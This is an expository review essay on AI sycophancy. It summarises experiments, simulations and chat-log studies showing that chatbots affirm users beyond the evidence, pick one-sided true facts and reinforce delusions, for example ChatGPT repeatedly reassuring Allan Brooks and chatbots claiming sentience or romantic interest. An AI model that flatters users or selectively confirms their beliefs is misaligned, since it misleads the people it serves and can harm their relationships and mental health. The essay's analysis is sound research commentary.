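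A request counts as the first if the person hasn't already had the answer, and the message's position in a chat is a poor guide to that. If the accountant asks in the fourth message whether ALS can begin with twitching alone, that is a new question with a true and slightly uncomfortable answer. If they ask the original question again in a new chat, an assistant without memory can't know they are repeating it. It will answer plainly and lead the accountant through the cycle once more. Refusing to answer would sometimes prevent that, but it would leave someone who was asking for the first time thinking there is a 30% chance they have a fatal disease, with no reason to lower that estimate.

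## How constant agreement changes what a person believes

The accountant in conversation A wants to hear that a feared thing isn't true, but people also turn to assistants to hear that they are right. Suppose a caterer skips a brother's birthday dinner to work at a well-paid wedding, and the brother is furious. The caterer tells an assistant the story and ends with "I did the right thing, didn't I?" If the caterer wants the choice approved rather than tested, this is validation-seeking. Someone who wants to know the answer might write the same sentence, so the caterer's reaction to an unwelcome answer is more telling than the wording. Someone who wanted approval is likely to argue, or to retell the story so the brother looks worse, until the assistant gives in.

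Most validation-seeking is harmless. It is more likely to distort a person's beliefs when the assistant is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or praise people more than the evidence warrants. Training on human feedback encourages sycophancy because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

### Sycophancy, warmth and correct agreement

An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by telling the caterer that the quarrel sounds miserable but that the brother has a point. A curt reply such as "You were right. Ignore him." can still be sycophantic. Agreement is sometimes correct. If the brother had said weeks earlier that he didn't mind, the assistant should say that the caterer did nothing wrong. Agreement is sycophantic when the assistant would have agreed even if the facts had been different.

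In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Suppose an assistant like that also sides with 90% of people who are in the right (a figure invented for this example). Its approval then multiplies the odds that a user was right by 0.90/0.51, or about 1.8, so a user who was 50% confident of being right should become 64% confident. If the assistant sided with everyone, its approval should not change the user's confidence at all.

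Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for affirming a person's actions, perspective or self-image, which can happen even when the assistant contradicts what the person literally said. If the caterer writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what was right for you", it is disagreeing with the caterer and complimenting them at the same time. The 2025 preprint of the same study, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, points to a less obvious form. When someone states a view and asks what to do next, an assistant that only offers suggestions has implicitly accepted the view.

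Sycophantic behaviours don't always increase together. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be either mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions affirmed users in 94% of replies to social questions, so a developer who measured only affirmation would have seen no difference between them. But the strong version accepted the user's framing more often (72% against 59%) and was more likely to tell both parties to the same quarrel that they weren't at fault (63% against 41%).

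A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to how sycophantic it is. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. Their ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but by only 0.46 on excitement. Tactful hedging may also be less of a danger than emotional validation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) analysed conversations with delusional users and found that longer runs of emotional validation were associated with weaker safety interventions later on (a correlation of about −0.33), while longer runs of indirect replies were associated with stronger ones (0.42). These correlations don't establish causation.

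### Experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from Reddit in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an assistant instructed to either affirm or disapprove.

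Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, from 1 to 7, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the average rating after sycophantic replies minus the average after the other replies.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
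| Imagined conflict, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Neither warm wording nor the supposed author of a reply made a detectable difference to either judgment, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Cheng and colleagues also found that half of the participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with three quarters in the other condition.

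People in the live chat also rated the sycophantic assistant's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were 13% more willing to bring it similar questions again. Many described it as objective or fair.

The main weakness is that the other assistant disapproved of what people had done, so the experiments can't separate the effect of being affirmed from the effect of being criticised. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral assistant but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Also, nobody in the live chat knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right to.

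### What later experiments found

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did.

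They also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an assistant had up to 12 conversations about situations in which approval could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic assistant were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble than people with the neutral one, but they felt more certain than people whose assistant challenged them. This suggests that criticism explains much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone else isn't quite the same as thinking you're right. Each conversation also started without memory of the last, so the assistant couldn't build on its earlier praise.

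The sycophantic assistant did change how people felt about other people. Its users became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). So the caterer might be no more certain about the birthday dinner but more willing to take the next quarrel to the assistant instead of a friend.

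Political opinions have shown clearer effects. Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants rated their views before and after a short conversation with a chatbot, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. Some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed, so the researchers could compare the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If the same is true of the bus driver in conversation B, the equations raised their confidence more than the compliments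 did, and the compliments kept them talking.

Naveed and Fain found less when they had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of an assistant. People changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions whichever version they used, and the average change in confidence didn't differ reliably between versions. But confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the version told to put accuracy first, compared with 4% for the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

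The most important contrary result comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger or how much tax someone owes. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for up to four minutes with an assistant, either an ordinary one or one told to be more supportive.

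The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with not talking to an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the two groups to move apart. With the more supportive assistant, 77% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the groups ended up about as far apart as if they had not talked to an AI.

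Sycophancy did affect decisions, but the ordinary assistant's useful information outweighed that effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than less frequent users, which fits this explanation. Users also found the more supportive assistant slightly less useful and enjoyable. But in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 54.6% of the 500 participants chose a sycophantic assistant over a neutral and a challenging one. Both results make sense if ordinary assistants already agree about as much as people like. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. All favoured the user's side, with no upward trend since 2024.

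These decisions differ from the caterer's in ways that probably matter. Few people have much pride at stake in how to divide three dollars, and nobody in the experiment returned to the same decision night after night.

### Evidence made to fit a guess

A person doesn't have to be vain or gullible for agreement to mislead them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider someone who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world. The person has a credence p(h) in each possible hypothesis h. They state one hypothesis, choosing each as often as they believe it, and the assistant produces an example d of the kind they would see if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over what the person might say, the probability of each example is

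p(d) = Σ p(d given h) × p(h),

which is exactly how likely the person already thought it was. When the chances match in this way, the evidence leaves a person's average credence unchanged, as the earlier proof about drift showed. A large group of such people would therefore get no closer to the truth on average, whereas fair examples would gradually lead them to it. An individual who keeps receiving examples of the same guess nevertheless becomes steadily surer of it. It is like consulting a source that repeats itself and counting each repetition as news.

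Batista and Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a typical wrong guess is "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, people stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from GPT-5.1.

| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
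|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary assistant grew more confident but did about as badly as those whose assistant was told to confirm their guess. A fifth group had an assistant that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to give. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't seem to be what kept the others from finding it. The comparison with random sequences may somewhat overstate the difference, because 16% of the people given random sequences left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. The task was also brief and abstract, and nobody cared about the answer the way the driver cares about the friction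 theory.

### A simulated delusional spiral

The best-known mathematical account of delusional spirals is a 2026 model by Chandra and colleagues, which Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) extend in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. It simulates an idealised user who talks to an assistant about a claim that is either true or false. The user begins with a credence of 50%, and each round has four steps:

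1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as they believe it. Someone with a credence of 70% in a claim argues for it 70% of the time.
2. The assistant looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The assistant reports one item. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, written π, it gives the report that best supports the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random.
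4. The user updates their credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every setting, varying π from 0 (an impartial assistant) to 1. They also varied whether the assistant could invent evidence and whether the user knew the assistant might be sycophantic. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident in the false answer.

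| | User assumes the assistant is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant may invent evidence** | Spirals are most common, and sycophancy makes them more so | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial assistant when π is 0.1 to 0.5. The rate falls once π reaches 0.6 |
| **Assistant reports only true facts** | Fewer spirals, but the rate still rises with π and is clearly higher even at 0.1 | Fewer than for an unsuspecting user, but more than with an impartial assistant once π reaches 0.2 |

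Stopping an assistant from making things up helps but isn't enough, because the assistant can still mislead someone by choosing which true facts to mention. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts.

The user who knows about sycophancy starts with no idea how sycophantic the assistant is (π) and has to estimate that while also judging whether the claim is true. On average this goes well. If π is high, the user notices that the evidence always matches whatever they have just said, stops trusting it and stays near 50% confidence in the claim. If π is low, they learn from the evidence and approach the truth. Problems arise at intermediate values of π, where the assistant is honest often enough to earn trust. For this user, an assistant that selects which true facts to present is more dangerous than one that invents evidence, probably because the selection is harder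 to detect.

The simulations also included an assistant that invented evidence at random. It generally caused fewer spirals in informed users than the sycophantic assistant did, but not when it invented evidence at rates of about 0.8 or higher, because random errors don't follow the user's opinions and so are harder to spot.

### Warning real users

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing the informed user on real people. In it, 2,610 people discussed a conflict of their own with a sycophantic assistant for eight turns. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being, a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI,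 or no banner.

Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the assistant a little less and see it as less objective, but neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warnings could still have had a small benefit, lowering people's sense of being right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations.

This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that users discount flattery. One difference is that the ordinary assistant in their study gave many reasons against the user's leaning. Ibrahim and colleagues told their assistant to treat whatever the user had done as justified, so even a suspicious user had little other information to judge by. These users came to think less of the assistant but kept the opinion of themselves that it had encouraged, whereas a perfectly rational user would have ignored the assistant.

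### A worked example

The figures in this part come from a separate calculation using the model's parameters, not from the published simulations. They assume the user trusts the assistant completely.

Evidence for a claim is 1.5 times as likely (0.6/0.4) if the claim is true as if it is false, so each supporting item multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 and each opposing item divides them by 1.5. Going from 50% to 99% credence means raising the odds from 1 to 99. This takes 12 more supporting items than opposing ones, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

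Now suppose the assistant reports only true facts but always picks the agreeable one if it has one. Let q be the user's credence in the false answer. When the user argues for that answer, the assistant can support it unless both facts point to the truth, which leaves a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When the user argues for the true answer, the assistant supports the false one only if both facts do, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. Overall, the chance that the next item supports the false answer is

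0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

This is more than half when q exceeds 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. Below that point, the user tends to drift back towards the truth. Above it, they tend to drift further away, even though every fact they hear is genuine.

| Credence in the false answer | Impartial assistant | Truthful, always selective | Always invents agreeable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
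| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

Each percentage is the chance that the next item supports the false answer. The top row shows that sycophancy can also help, because a selective assistant gives someone who is already nearly right even less misleading evidence than an impartial one would. It harms people who have, by chance, seen a few misleading facts that pushed them past the tipping point.

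Suppose a user starts out 50% sure of each of two answers and keeps talking until they are 99% sure of one. They settle on the false answer about 0.8% of the time with an impartial assistant and about 15% of the time with the truthful but selective one. With an assistant that always invents agreeable evidence, this happens 50% of the time, because the truth no longer affects what the user hears.

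The same limit that makes a climb like the driver's rare in a rational person also protects the informed user. If they start out 50% sure and their assumptions about the assistant are correct, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a false answer can't exceed 1/99, or about 1%, averaged over all the sycophancy rates they thought possible. Sycophancy still raises the risk because the chance can be higher at particular rates. But most of the danger in the model comes from wrongly assuming that the assistant chooses its facts impartially.

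### Where the model departs from real conversations

The user in the model considers one yes-or-no question. They can't discover that the question rests on a mistake or split it in two, the way the nurse in conversation C did. They also know exactly how strong each piece of evidence is, whereas the driver may treat an equation as strong evidence when it is no evidence at all.

The user in the model also sometimes argues for the answer they think is less likely, which protects them. If they always argued for the answer they currently thought more likely, the tipping point for the truthful, selective assistant would fall from 71% to 50%. Many people argue that way, so the model may understate the risk in this respect.

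The model leaves out outside evidence, which works in the other direction. By the same arithmetic, if the user also saw one impartial fact elsewhere for every reply from the selective assistant, the tipping point would rise to about 92%. With two such facts per reply there would be no tipping point, because even someone certain of the false answer would hear more against it than for it. Ghosh and colleagues include the quality of a person's other sources among the factors that determine whether their opinion settles into a delusional state. A driver who showed the theory to a physicist every few days would be much safer, provided they believed the physicist as readily as the assistant.

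The simulated user also never gets bored, goes to bed or drops the subject. Every conversation lasts 100 rounds, and that length matters a great deal. Eight agreeable items in a row would take someone from 50% to only 96%, so nobody in the model could spiral within the eight turns that Cheng and colleagues allowed. Short experiments therefore can't confirm or refute the model. A round isn't the same as a message, though, since one long, persuasive reply might count for several items.

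The value of π for a real assistant is also uncertain. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Depending on which figure is closer to the real value, an informed user who faces invented evidence is either near the point where the sycophancy becomes obvious or in the range where it is harder to detect.

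For these reasons, the model can't predict how many people will spiral. Chandra and colleagues warn that even a tiny increase in risk would affect many people, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million. That is true, but the simulations don't provide the percentage for real users. They also count any confident false belief as "catastrophic", even one about a film's release date. The model leaves out sleep, loneliness and mental illness, which may matter in a real delusional spiral. It does show that someone could reason flawlessly from what they hear and still end up badly wrong, so a spiral doesn't prove that the person was foolish.

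The simulated assistant is also more even-handed than some real ones, because it agrees with the user's doubts as readily as with their hopes. When the driver asked whether the friction theory was nonsense, the simulated assistant would have looked for evidence that it was. The assistant in conversation B defended the theory instead, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that real chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence too. In the model, a user who starts out only 10% confident in a false theory, as the driver did, spends most of the early rounds arguing against it, with the assistant agreeing. Even if the assistant always invents agreeable evidence, such a user has less than a one in a thousand chance of ending up 99% sure of the theory.

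## Rabbit holes in recommendation feeds and long chats

In nine days, the bus driver in conversation B went from a question about the speed of light to a theory of everything. People call this falling down a rabbit hole. Each step follows naturally from the last, but together the steps take a person to much more extreme material than they would otherwise have come across. That comparison is essential because someone looking for extreme material from the start would probably have found it anyway.

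Researchers argued about rabbit holes on YouTube for years before they studied them in chats. Some thought the system recommends stronger material than people asked for because such material keeps them watching. Others thought people look for this material and use whichever system supplies it. A person's interest may also change what the system offers, which then increases that interest.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the recommendation system pushes people toward extreme videos, even people with no previous interest should end up watching them, and changing the system should prevent this. If people seek out the videos themselves, most viewers should be people who already held extreme views, and changing the system should make little difference. If the system and people's interests amplify each other, a slight interest should grow over time, and grow faster with some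 systems than with others.

### How a feed can amplify an interest

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person next. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled how it might amplify an interest. In their model, a person's interest in an item, such as a category of videos, is a number μ, which is positive if they like it and negative if they don't. Each round has four steps:

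1. The system shows the person some items.
2. The person clicks on each one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so they click more often on what already interests them.
3. Their interest in each item they saw changes by a small amount δ. It becomes μ + δ after a click and μ − δ otherwise.
4. The system updates its estimate of what they like and chooses again.

The average change in interest each time the person sees an item is pδ − (1 − p)δ, or (2p − 1)δ.

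| Current interest μ | Chance of a click | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | −0.46δ |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | +0.24δ |
| 2 | 88% | +0.76δ |

If δ is positive, a slight liking tends to grow and a slight dislike tends to deepen, and both changes speed up. Suppose δ is 0.01 and someone clicks on 62% of the videos they see about lost civilisations. If random variation in their clicks averages out, they will click on 90% after seeing about 330 more.

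Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it keeps moving away from where it started without limit. They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens if the system never stops recommending an item. It happens even if the system picks items at random, but much more slowly. In their simulations, a system that had perfect information about the person's interests and always showed their favourites drove those interests to extremes faster than systems that had to estimate them by trial and error. In this model, the person's own reactions cause the drift and the recommender controls its speed. To prevent the drift, Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that nobody sees any one item too often.

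The model leaves out boredom. People often lose interest in things they have seen too much of, and the proof doesn't apply to people who do. Only studies of real viewers can show how common the runaway pattern is.

### What the YouTube audits found

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces the debate to Zeynep Tufekci, who suggested in 2018 that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. A year later, the journalist Kevin Roose described how one viewer had drifted into the alt-right through YouTube. The first audits reached different conclusions. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) found that the algorithm favoured mainstream media over fringe channels, while a large audit published in 2020 found that its recommendations could lead viewers to extremist channels. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes drift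 in the opposite direction, in a study where happier videos gradually replaced sad and negative ones.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that pose as viewers. As the accounts followed recommendations, a growing share of the videos came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for accounts posing as right-leaning viewers, though the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology. The growing share is some evidence that YouTube's recommendations push viewers toward problematic channels. But because the accounts were automated, the study could only measure what YouTube recommends and not what people choose to watch.

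*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) looked at real people's viewing and set four conditions for a rabbit hole. Only 0.17% of video visits, by 7.3% of participants, met the first condition, which was following a recommendation to a video from an "alternative" or extremist channel. Very few cases met all four. Subscribers to extremist channels accounted for 49% of the times someone followed a recommendation to an extremist video. Longer sessions did not lead to more exposure, although they should if the system steadily pushes people further.

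Experiments can more clearly separate the effect of recommendations from users' own preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) trained bots on real users' viewing histories and had them follow only the recommendations. On average, the bots ended up with less partisan videos than the users had chosen. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube with recommendations that the researchers had slanted. The slant had little effect on their political opinions.

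For most viewers, then, their own preferences explain more of what they watch than YouTube's recommendations do. These studies can't rule out a slow change over years or a large effect on a few people. They also can't show that Tufekci was wrong in 2018, because most of the careful ones used data from after YouTube's 2019 announcement that it would recommend fewer borderline videos.

### What carries over to chat

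A feed can only recommend videos that someone has made, so a viewer with an unusual theory soon runs out of videos about it. An assistant writes each reply for one person, so the driver could always get another equation. Adding new items, the remedy that Jiang and colleagues proposed, doesn't help here either, because every reply is already a new item and all of them are about the friction theory.

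The driver also gives the assistant far more information than a click would. Someone who watches a video about gravity may be curious, bored or scornful, but the driver explains the theory in full and says which parts seem most exciting. YouTube researchers could check whether viewers had subscribed to extremist channels beforehand. Nobody has a similar record of what the driver would have believed without the assistant, so it is harder to tell whether the assistant led the driver toward the theory or the driver was already inclined to believe it.

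Recommenders tailor content to each user, while developers train language models mostly on the combined preferences of all users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots could therefore trap a whole population in one false belief. Models learn opinions from people and repeat them, people become more confident in those opinions, and developers train the next model on what those people say.

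In their mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which pools what all the users believe. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. Each round trip multiplies the weight of those opinions by

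(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the number of users times the two trust weights, λ₁λ₂, is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. The users become increasingly certain of an answer that, with probability 1, isn't exactly right. With 100 users, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. With a single user, λ₁λ₂ has to exceed 1, so at least one party must trust the other more than itself. A driver who trusts the assistant over their own doubts, while the assistant accepts most of what they say, could meet that condition. The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the final answer will be, so it could be close to correct.

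Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics, with the same small language model playing everyone. Opinions converged near one extreme or the other on all four. To look for the effect in real use, they examined about 838,000 conversations from a public ChatGPT site. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages to GPT-4 narrowed over the year, but in messages to GPT-3.5 it widened. The trend in variety turned downwards when new model versions arrived. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The evidence concerns variety across many people, so we can learn little from it about whether any one of them fell down a rabbit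 hole.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, examines long chats in much more detail, but only for people who had come to harm. Nineteen people contributed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. They volunteered through a survey or a support group, and journalists referred some of them. All the remaining logs contain delusions because the researchers excluded those that showed no sign of them.

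The team defined 28 types of message, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Gemini 3 then labelled every message. When people checked a sample of 560 judgments, they agreed with 78%, but most of the errors were labels applied where they didn't belong. For example, a majority of human raters accepted only 4 of 13 labels for messages that attributed "grand significance" to the user or their ideas. The reported share of chatbot messages that did this, 37.5%, is therefore probably too high.

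The paper gives two figures for how many of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The figure is more than 80% in the introduction, but more than 70% in the caption of the chart it cites. The chart averages the participants' individual rates, whereas pooling all the messages would give the heaviest users more weight. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the most common sycophantic code, positive affirmation, comes to about 64% of messages if pooled and 65% if averaged. The text also lists six codes as sycophantic, but the final table has only five. The sixth, claiming a unique connection with the user, appears in less than 10% of chatbot messages, many of which must have been sycophantic in other ways too. The paper doesn't reconcile the figures. The lower one is safer to use, since it accompanies the data and is the only one on the study's project page.

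Moore's team also asked which messages came before long stretches of further conversation. For each code, they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Conversations were also longer when the chatbot exaggerated its abilities or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

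The equation can't show that these messages kept people talking. The number of messages remaining is the conversation's total length multiplied by the fraction still to come, so once the equation accounts for a message's position, it mostly compares messages from long conversations with messages from short ones. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people may only become romantic in conversations that were going to be long anyway. People who talk for hours may also be more likely to fall in love with a chatbot. And much of the comparison is with ordinary requests for help, which naturally end sooner.

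The order of messages is somewhat more informative. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This is consistent with the chatbot following the user's lead, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot influenced the user.

### Which side kept the delusions going

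Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The person voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, the person becomes surer, and the conversation then gives the chatbot more to agree with. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

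To illustrate the idea, the researchers ran 300 ten-turn conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both a worker with some degree of paranoia and the chatbot the worker confided in. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But they had told the model how paranoid the worker was and what attitude the chatbot should take, and no human took part. They also say that much of their proposal is speculative.

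*New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a later article in *Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience* that develops a similar idea, an "amplification spiral". The article suggests that the danger comes from a combination of three habits: chatbots copy a user's way of speaking, produce highly personal content and avoid contradicting people. This is also a hypothesis, though researchers can measure each habit separately. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment and worsening symptoms, and also to short-term relief from loneliness. The paper draws on existing research, so it adds no new test of which side drives a spiral.

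Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) attempted such a test in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using the logs of the same 19 people. In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later such messages more likely, but this influence fades. They estimated how strong the influence was at first and how many turns it took to lose half its strength. The last column below combines these two estimates with how often such messages occurred to show how much the influence typically multiplied the odds of another delusional message.

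| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Typical effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect almost vanished within a few turns. The chatbot's messages affected the user less at first, but their effect lasted longer. The largest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A version of the statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs much worse, which counts against the idea that the users drove the delusions and the chatbot only echoed them.

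The chatbot's influence on itself makes sense, since the model's input includes its own earlier replies. This suggests that even without sycophancy, an assistant could keep supporting a false theory by staying consistent with what it had already written.

The model shows only that one kind of message helps to predict another. Mehta and colleagues point out that this is necessary for causal influence but doesn't prove it. If a conversation stays on the same subject for 30 messages, delusional messages will cluster, and some of that clustering may look like influence. The model also doesn't account for errors in the automatic labels. An experiment could settle whether the influence is causal, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

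### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman (*New York Times*, 2025), reconstructs it from the full transcript. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after watching a video with his young son. He remarked that physics seemed to describe a four-dimensional world in a two-dimensional way, and the chatbot praised the insight. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, he and the chatbot developed a new kind of mathematics that the chatbot said could break the encryption protecting the internet, and Brooks warned government agencies.

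He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to Gemini, another company's assistant, which put the chance that it was true near zero.

Hill and Freedman then gave parts of Brooks's conversation to Gemini and Claude and let them continue it. Both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Gemini dismissed the theory in a fresh conversation but supported it when given a transcript in which an assistant already had. This informal test covers only one conversation, but it is close to the experiment Mehta and colleagues couldn't run, because it changes the model and keeps the history the same. It suggests that the conversation history mattered at least as much as which company's assistant Brooks was using.

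Brooks started with an ordinary question and kept trying to check the answer, so he does not seem to have been searching for a delusion either. His mistake was to check it mostly with the same source, in the same conversation. He later helped Moore's team find participants for their study.

### Testing the app people actually use

Most researchers test chatbots automatically, through the programming interface (API) that companies provide for developers. Ordinary users talk to an app, which may add its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), by a Princeton team that includes Tufekci, tests whether chatbots behave the same way in both. The team wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania, psychosis and home-made science. A language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in the app and through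 the API, which made 56 conversations. In the app, research assistants copied and pasted every message by hand. Two of them graded each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back, and bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and weighted each instance from 1 to 3 for strength.

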